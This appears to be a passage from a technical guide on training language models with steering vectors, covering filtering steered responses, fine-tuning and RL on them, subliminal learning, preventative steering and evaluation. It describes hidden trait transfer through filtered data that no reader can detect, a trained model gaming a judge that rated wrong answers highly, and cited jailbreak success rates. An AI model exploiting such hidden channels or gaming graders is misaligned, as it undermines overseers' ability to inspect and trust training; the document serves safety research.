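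Simple bugs can do more damage than a weak judge. Aamir and Bin Adil first recorded 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones for a small model on trivia questions, because their program searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". They noticed the error because they had already read wrong answers in the transcripts.

High ratings don't guarantee useful training data either. When Cegin and colleagues used the early quality vector in Gemma-2-9B without examples, their judge's ratings for fluency and label match fell by about 2%, yet the classifiers' F1 score rose by 4.6 points. The final test should measure what the trained model does on the held-out prompts, and use a different judge or human readers. If the same judge selects the examples and grades the trained model, the model can score well by repeating whatever the judge wrongly rated highly during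 selection.

### Checking honesty against the model's own answers

For honesty, researchers can give the judge evidence that the response doesn't contain. They can ask the unsteered model each question ten times in neutral wording, much as MASK does to establish a model's beliefs, and compare the answers with the steered response:

| Unsteered answers about the date of a battle | Steered response | Decision |
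|---|---|---|
| 1815 nine times out of ten | Gives 1815 | Keep |
| 1815 nine times out of ten | Claims not to know | Discard |
| Seven different dates | Claims not to know | Keep |
| Seven different dates | Gives one date confidently | Discard |

This keeps the filter from favouring answers just because they express doubt, and the neutral answers can also serve as unsteered controls. The answers still need a separate check against the facts, because a model can be consistently wrong, and training on its wrong answers would reinforce the error.

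The method fails when even neutral questions don't draw out the model's knowledge, as often happened with the censored Qwen models. Their false answers could be perfectly consistent, in which case the filter would keep them and discard the honest responses. On topics where this happens, researchers need outside facts, or another way to draw out the model's knowledge, to tell which steered responses are honest.

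## Training the unsteered model to keep the behaviour

A steered model shows the behaviour only while a program adds the vector. For the model to keep the behaviour without the vector, researchers have to change its weights. They can fine-tune it on the steered responses they accepted, or steer some of the rollouts during reinforcement learning so that more of them receive a reward. Ostermann and colleagues list easy reversal as one of the advantages of steering, but training loses this advantage because fine-tuning is hard to undo.

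### Copying the steered model

Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the steered model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability under the model in training, which has no vector. Fine-tuning on steered responses minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(q)\big]$$

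The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the steered model, so training can lower only the KL divergence, which reaches zero when the unsteered model gives every response the same probability as the steered one. Context distillation uses a loss of the same form, except that $q$ is produced by adding a prompt instead of a steering vector.

Suppose a question allows two responses, a confident guess and an admission of ignorance. The unsteered model admits ignorance with probability 0.0001, and the steered model with probability $q = 0.1$. If $p$ is the trained model's probability of admitting ignorance, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of $p$ is $p - q$. At the start this is −0.0999, so training pushes strongly towards the admission even though the unsteered model almost never makes one. The push weakens as $p$ approaches 0.1.

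A perfect copy of the steered model would also guess in the other 90% of cases. Filtering leaves only the steered model's accepted responses to copy, so a model that copied them perfectly would always admit ignorance on this question. The training set therefore also needs ordinary answers to questions the model can answer.

### Why the vector must be off during training

If the program kept adding the vector during the update, the model would already predict the steered responses as well as it could. In the example, $p$ would start at 0.1, the slope would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from unfiltered responses.

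Training on filtered responses with the vector on would still change the weights, but the vector would supply much of the increase in the behaviour. If the vector raises the behaviour's rate from 0.01% to 10%, it adds about 7.0 to the log-odds. Training with the vector on until the rate reaches 50% then requires the weights to add only another 2.2. Assuming that the two effects add, the rate falls to about 0.09% when the vector is removed. If the model is instead trained to 50% with the vector off, the rate stays at 50% because the weights produce the whole increase.

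Preventative steering exploits this effect. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues add the vector for an unwanted trait while they fine-tune on data that would teach it, then remove the vector. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) explains that with the vector added during training, the weights don't have to encode the trait.

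Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training period, each in 20 question-and-answer forms. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. They tried two ways to bring hallucination back to its original level. Adding the hallucination vector during training left accuracy at 79%, so the weights had learned most of the facts but little of the extra hallucination. Subtracting the vector after ordinary training left accuracy at 37%.

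In their second experiment, they fine-tuned the model on its own responses, which gave it nothing new to learn, while adding a vector for sycophancy or hallucination. After they removed the vector, both traits had fallen from their normal levels to about zero. Training had apparently changed the weights to cancel the vector. Leaving an honesty vector on during training with ordinary answers could therefore make the model less honest than it was before training.

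Adding the vector during training sometimes only partly prevents the model from learning the behaviour. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that raised hallucination or sycophancy to between 89% and 100%. When they added the matching vector during training, at a strength of 3, hallucination still reached 70% to 95% and sycophancy 28% to 76%. They steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain part of the difference. A vector left on by mistake would therefore weaken the training by an amount that is hard to predict.

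Researchers could also subtract the vector during training, so the weights have to compensate for it. That might teach the behaviour faster, but the finished model could show more of the behaviour than the examples do. Training with the vector switched off is a simpler place to start.

### Tests of training on steered text

Few experiments have tested this step directly, and the closest come from research on subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. In the main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model, the teacher, writes lists of numbers under a system prompt to love owls. Another copy, the student, trains on those lists and comes to prefer owls too, although the lists never mention them.

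Blank and colleagues used a steering vector instead of a system prompt to push a model towards styles such as pirate speech, Shakespearean English and brevity while it wrote lists of numbers. They then trained an unsteered copy on the lists. They also tried random vectors. In every case, the copy's activations moved in the direction of the vector, but its ordinary writing took on the style only if the vector itself could produce that style well. The vectors for baby talk and youth slang had worked in fewer than 20% of the steered model's responses, and the copy did not pick up those styles. Training does not make up for a weak vector, at least when the training text doesn't show the behaviour.

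Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, come closest to testing a rare behaviour. They optimised vectors to make four models name a certain animal or produce one of eight phrases that a safety-trained model would not ordinarily write in response to any prompt, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". They then had the steered models write lists of numbers and trained student models on 10,000 of these lists. In all four models, lists from steered models transferred both the animals and the phrases better than lists from prompted models did, averaged over topics.

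Training the student on steered text made the phrases more probable, but they remained unlikely. According to Morgulis and Hewitt, the change in the student's activations was too small to overcome its existing tendencies and safety training.

These experiments set a much harder task than the one researchers face here, because the training text contained only numbers. Someone teaching a model to admit ignorance would train it on the admissions themselves, which should have a far larger effect. None of the studies tests that case for a behaviour that good prompts rarely produce. They show that a vector can still have an effect after it is removed, but not how often a model trained on ordinary steered examples would produce the behaviour.

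Transfer also depends on the training settings. Blank and colleagues found weaker and less consistent learning when they updated all the weights than when they used LoRA, and animal preferences from prompted teachers did not transfer at all. They also needed an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately. Plain gradient descent failed even when it reached a similar training loss. Morgulis and Hewitt used steered teachers and got transfer when they updated all the weights. They also got it with plain gradient descent after searching for suitable settings. A failed first attempt may therefore only need a different learning rate. Morgulis and Hewitt's results also varied between runs on the same topic, so a single run is weak evidence for or against transfer.

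### Steered and prompted teachers

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) compared steered and prompted teachers in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 30,000 number lists for each animal. Gemma students learned slightly more from steered teachers, but Llama students learned far more from prompted ones, and some of them named the target animal almost every time. Morgulis and Hewitt had found prompted lists effective in only one of their four models, so neither kind of teacher is better for every model.

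Students of steered and prompted teachers had different activations even when they behaved alike. In students of steered teachers, the change in activations closely matched the teacher's steering vector and peaked at the layer where Hadley and Gultepe had added it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such match, though Blank and colleagues report that such students do learn a vector that matches the prompt's effect.

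The two groups measured different vectors, which may explain much of this disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the shift that the system prompt caused on the number tasks. A student could learn the second vector and show little similarity to the first. But that doesn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to train a new steering vector directly on the prompted lists.

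### Side effects that survive filtering

Subliminal learning shows that responses can influence the student in ways no reader can see. A filter that removes responses containing wrong dates or harmful instructions cannot remove these influences.

In one experiment, Blank and colleagues had the teacher write code under a prompt to love cats. They removed every sample that contained the word "cat" and had another model look for subtler references, but the student still learned the preference. Hadley and Gultepe found that adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They infer that the signal travels mainly through accidental connections inside the model, so a better judge of the text would not find it.

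The method described here meets the conditions for this transfer, because the steered model and the model in training start from the same weights. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on number lists generated by a cat-loving copy of itself, it named cats 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. In four other sizes of Qwen2.5 trained on the same lists, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Transfer between Qwen and another model family, OLMo, also failed.

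If the student learns the teacher's whole vector, it should also learn what that vector does on other prompts. For example, if an honesty vector also makes the model more willing to follow harmful requests, the student might become more compliant even when all the accepted examples are honest and harmless. This is an inference from these experiments, which transferred preferences, styles and phrases. Morgulis and Hewitt do cite earlier work in which subliminal training made students generally more misaligned, though the effects were modest.

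Researchers can reduce the risk by adding a prompt, which lets them use weaker steering. They could also steer a different model and train the target on its responses, since hidden signals hardly pass between different models. This works poorly for honesty, because the other model's "I don't know" would reflect its own gaps in knowledge rather than the target's. Another option is to have the unsteered model reword the accepted responses. Hadley and Gultepe cite work in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal. The steered model should not do the rewording, because Blank and colleagues transmitted a preference for tigers through paraphrases written by a biased teacher. Rewording could also turn a frank answer back into a confident guess, so researchers would have to filter the responses again.

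Researchers may be able to inspect the data before training. Hadley and Gultepe found that the original model's average gradient on steered number lists correlated with the teacher's vector. Researchers could compare the gradient of their own training set with vectors for traits they want to avoid, such as harmful compliance. A low similarity would be weak reassurance, since they can check only for traits they have thought of.

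### Putting the vector into the weights

Other methods skip the sampling. One trains the weights so that the model's activations match the steered ones. In simplified form, the loss at a layer $\ell$ is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert h^{(\ell)}_\theta(x) - \big(h^{(\ell)}_0(x) + \alpha v\big)\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_0$ is the original model's activation and $h_\theta$ the activation of the model in training. Zou and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2023, the LoRRA training that raised honesty on MASK by about as much as a short prompt did. *Representation Tuning* (2024) describes a version for honesty. It builds vectors from true and false statements, then fine-tunes with a loss that rewards both similarity to the vector and the right output tokens. For comparison, it also trains on the output tokens alone.

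Adding $\alpha v$ to a constant term at the layer's output solves the simplified loss perfectly without any training, because it has exactly the same effect as steering at every token. Activation matching therefore makes the vector permanent, along with every side effect, and it provides no sampled responses from which to filter out the bad ones. If steering produces the behaviour in 10% of responses, matching the activations exactly also produces it in 10%.

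Weight arithmetic works on the weights themselves. *WAQS* (2026) describes its basic form, task arithmetic, which subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and then adds or subtracts the difference. Fierro and Roger proposed a contrastive version in 2025. Researchers fine-tune one copy on examples of the behaviour and another on examples of its opposite, and compute

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

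This applies the idea of a contrast pair to weights. If both training sets happen to make answers shorter, that change appears in both copies and the subtraction removes most of it. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses the method as a baseline for making Gemma-3-4B refuse harmful requests, and tries strengths from 0.5 to 2.5. At 1.5, the baseline's refusal rate on harmful requests is close to that of the paper's own, more selective method. As with a steering vector, the strength still needs tuning to limit refusals of harmless requests.

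Weight arithmetic still requires the first copy of the model to learn from scarce examples of the behaviour. Accepted steered responses could supply those examples, and unsteered responses to the same prompts could serve as examples of the opposite.

### Steering the rollouts in reinforcement learning

Supervised training copies responses that someone has already accepted. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new responses as it improves, and a vector can help it find rewarded ones along the way. Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, do this for problems whose answers a program can check. Their method, Activation-Space Exploration (ASE), builds its own vectors during training from the model's successes and failures. Each round goes as follows:

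1. The program samples eight responses to each problem. Two come from the unsteered model and two from each of three steering vectors. Until there are enough data for vectors, all eight come from the unsteered model.
2. A checker gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. GRPO updates the weights, using steered and unsteered responses together.
4. For each problem with both correct and incorrect responses, the program matches correct ones with incorrect ones at random. It runs each pair through the model without steering, averages the activations over each response, and stores the difference.
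5. Once it has stored enough pairs, it sorts the differences into three clusters and replaces the vectors.

Each new vector starts as the average difference within its cluster:

$$\hat u_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{b\in C_k}\big(h_b^+ - h_b^-\big)$$

This is the CAA formula applied to a cluster $C_k$, with a correct and an incorrect solution in place of the two answer letters. Clustering keeps different kinds of success apart, since averaging them together might cancel them out. The program matches each new direction to the most similar old one and averages the two, which prevents abrupt changes in the vectors as the data change. It then scales each vector to length one and adds it at one layer with a strength of 0.5.

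For the update, the program first compares each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage $A_i$ is about 2.5 and that of the others about −0.35. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. The loss is

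$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,w_{i,t}\,\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the unsteered model's probability of token $t$ after the update divided by its probability before the update. Clipping the ratio limits how much a single update can gain from changing the token's probability. The importance weight $w_{i,t}$ corrects for some of the tokens coming from a steered model.

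### How much the vectors contributed

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. The first score below is the average accuracy of the responses, and the second is the share of problems with at least one correct response. They tested without a vector except where marked in the table.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | At least one correct in eight (%) |
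|---|---|---|
| None | 18.74 | 39.31 |
| None, steered at test | 18.86 | 40.09 |
| GRPO | 25.47 | 42.50 |
| ASE with shuffled labels | 27.56 | 44.46 |
| ASE with random directions | 27.76 | 45.62 |
| ASE with reversed directions | 27.87 | 45.15 |
| ASE | 30.34 | 48.85 |
| ASE, steered at test | 30.85 | 49.09 |

ASE beat GRPO by 4.87 percentage points with the same number of rollouts, and the gain remained after the vectors were removed. Steering the untrained model did little to improve individual answers, raising accuracy by only 0.12 points. The vectors therefore helped mainly by widening the range of responses available for training.

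Nearly half of the gain did not depend on which way the vectors pointed. Random directions produced 47% of it, and reversed vectors, which point from correct solutions towards incorrect ones, produced 49%. The tables give no error margins for these averages, so the three altered versions can't be ranked reliably, but the full method is clearly ahead of all of them. The successes and failures seem to contain useful information about which direction to steer, and variety alone accounts for much of the rest of the gain.

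Zeng and colleagues separately checked how much steering widened the range of responses. On each of 954 problems with images, they compared eight unsteered responses from a fixed model with eight from the mixed scheme. The share of problems with at least one correct response rose from 54.09% to 56.50%, a net gain of 23 problems. This gain is useful when training covers thousands of problems, but it is small compared with making a rare behaviour common.

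Gains over GRPO varied among the other models. A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, gained 5.41 points in visual mathematics. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 1.87 points in mathematics and only 0.03 on other subjects. Training took little extra time, with steps taking 0.9% longer for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 7.1% longer for the vision-language model.

### ASE needs some successes to start

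ASE can build a vector only from problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If all eight responses fail, there is no correct response to pair with an incorrect one. The untrained model in the table was already right 18.74% of the time, so mixed results were common.

At a base rate of 0.01%, about one group of eight responses in 1,250 would contain a success, usually yielding a single pair. In Zeng and colleagues' vision-language run, the cluster for each of the three vectors held at least 77 pairs, for a total of at least 231. Collecting that many would take roughly 290,000 groups, or 2.3 million responses. Those responses would include more than 200 successes, and the researchers could fine-tune on them directly.

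A CAA vector built from written answers could start the process. The program could use it for some early rollouts and switch to ASE's own vectors once successes appear. Zeng and colleagues start without vectors and do not test this version. It would also have a second problem, in the importance weights.

### Importance weights cancel much of the benefit

The update is meant to improve the unsteered model, but most of its data come from steered ones. Importance weighting is the standard correction. For each token of a steered response, the program computes

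$$w_{i,t} = \min\left(c,\ \frac{\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\tilde\pi_k(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the unsteered model before the update, $\tilde\pi_k$ is the same model with vector $k$ added, and $c$ is a cap on the weight.

Suppose an admission of ignorance starts with a token that has a probability of 0.001 in the unsteered model and 0.2 in the steered one. Its weight is 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005. Steering makes the token appear 200 times as often, but each appearance counts 1/200 as much, so on average the push towards that token is the same as without steering. The cap doesn't help, because it only lowers large weights.

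This is what the correction is designed to do. For any quantity $f$,

$$\sum_y \tilde\pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\tilde\pi(y)}\,f(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,f(y)$$

so a weighted average over steered samples equals a plain average over unsteered ones. Steering still makes the signal steadier, since many small pushes replace a rare large one. But supervised training on the same token would start with a slope of about 0.2 in its log-odds, while the weighted update averages about 0.001, leaving aside the way GRPO rescales rewards.

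The correction is incomplete, which helps ASE. The program computes each weight given the tokens that came before, so it corrects for the choice of the current token but not for the choice of earlier ones. For example, after "I don't", the unsteered model may give "know" a probability of 0.90 and the steered model 0.95, which makes the weight about 0.95. Later tokens therefore train at nearly full strength. The model could become very good at finishing such an admission but still almost never start one.

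This may matter little in mathematics, because a correct solution seldom depends on one very improbable token. But refusals and admissions of ignorance often depend on their first few words, and the weights suppress those tokens.

Removing the weights, or setting a minimum for them, would let steered tokens count for more. But the update would no longer estimate how to improve the unsteered model, and it might become unstable when the two models differ greatly. More cautiously, researchers could fine-tune on accepted steered responses until the unsteered model shows the behaviour in perhaps 10% of its own responses, then continue with ordinary reinforcement learning and no vector. This order worked in Clay and colleagues' quotation experiment, although their fine-tuning used a supplied text.

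### Testing the trained model

In the final tests, researchers run the trained model without the vector or the system prompt that helped to generate its examples. They sample responses to the held-out prompts, measure how often the behaviour appears, and compare this with the original base rate. As before, they include questions where the behaviour would be wrong.

Capability and safety need testing again too, even if the steered model passed, because fine-tuning has side effects of its own. In Tang and colleagues' study of preventative steering, MMLU scores moved by less than 5 points within any series of strengths. (The paper gives a maximum of 2.1 points, but its own range for Llama is 58.0% to 62.9%.) Meanwhile, the success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark changed enormously when they added the hallucination vector during training:

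| Model | Successful attacks, trained without the vector | Successful attacks, trained with the vector | Hallucination remaining with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusals far more than the trait it was meant to control. The change made these models safer, but the training examples had probably done much of the earlier damage. After fine-tuning on the hallucination data, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 8% after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data. Safety benchmarks can also disagree. With the sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 59% of the unsafe requests in one benchmark, up from 42%, while its score for harmful answers in another fell from 67% to 61%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may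 be chance, but the results still justify using several benchmarks.

The behaviour may also fade if someone trains the model further. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering into the weights of five models, then gave them further, harmless training. An edit that removed refusals lost 69% of its effect on average after supervised fine-tuning but only 2% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Further training reversed only 0.4% of the edit itself, so detecting the loss would require checking new responses rather than the weights.

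To find out whether the vector was worth using, researchers need a second copy of the model, trained on accepted responses to the best prompt. Both copies should get the same number of examples, mix of questions and training settings, with several runs of each. A third copy, trained on ordinary unsteered responses, shows how much fine-tuning alone changes the results. With 500 test responses per copy, behaviour rates of 40% and 38% would be indistinguishable, and the prompt would be the better choice because it is simpler. If the best prompt yields too few accepted responses for the training sets to be the same size, researchers should give both methods the same sampling budget, train on whatever each one yields, and report how many responses they sampled for each accepted example.
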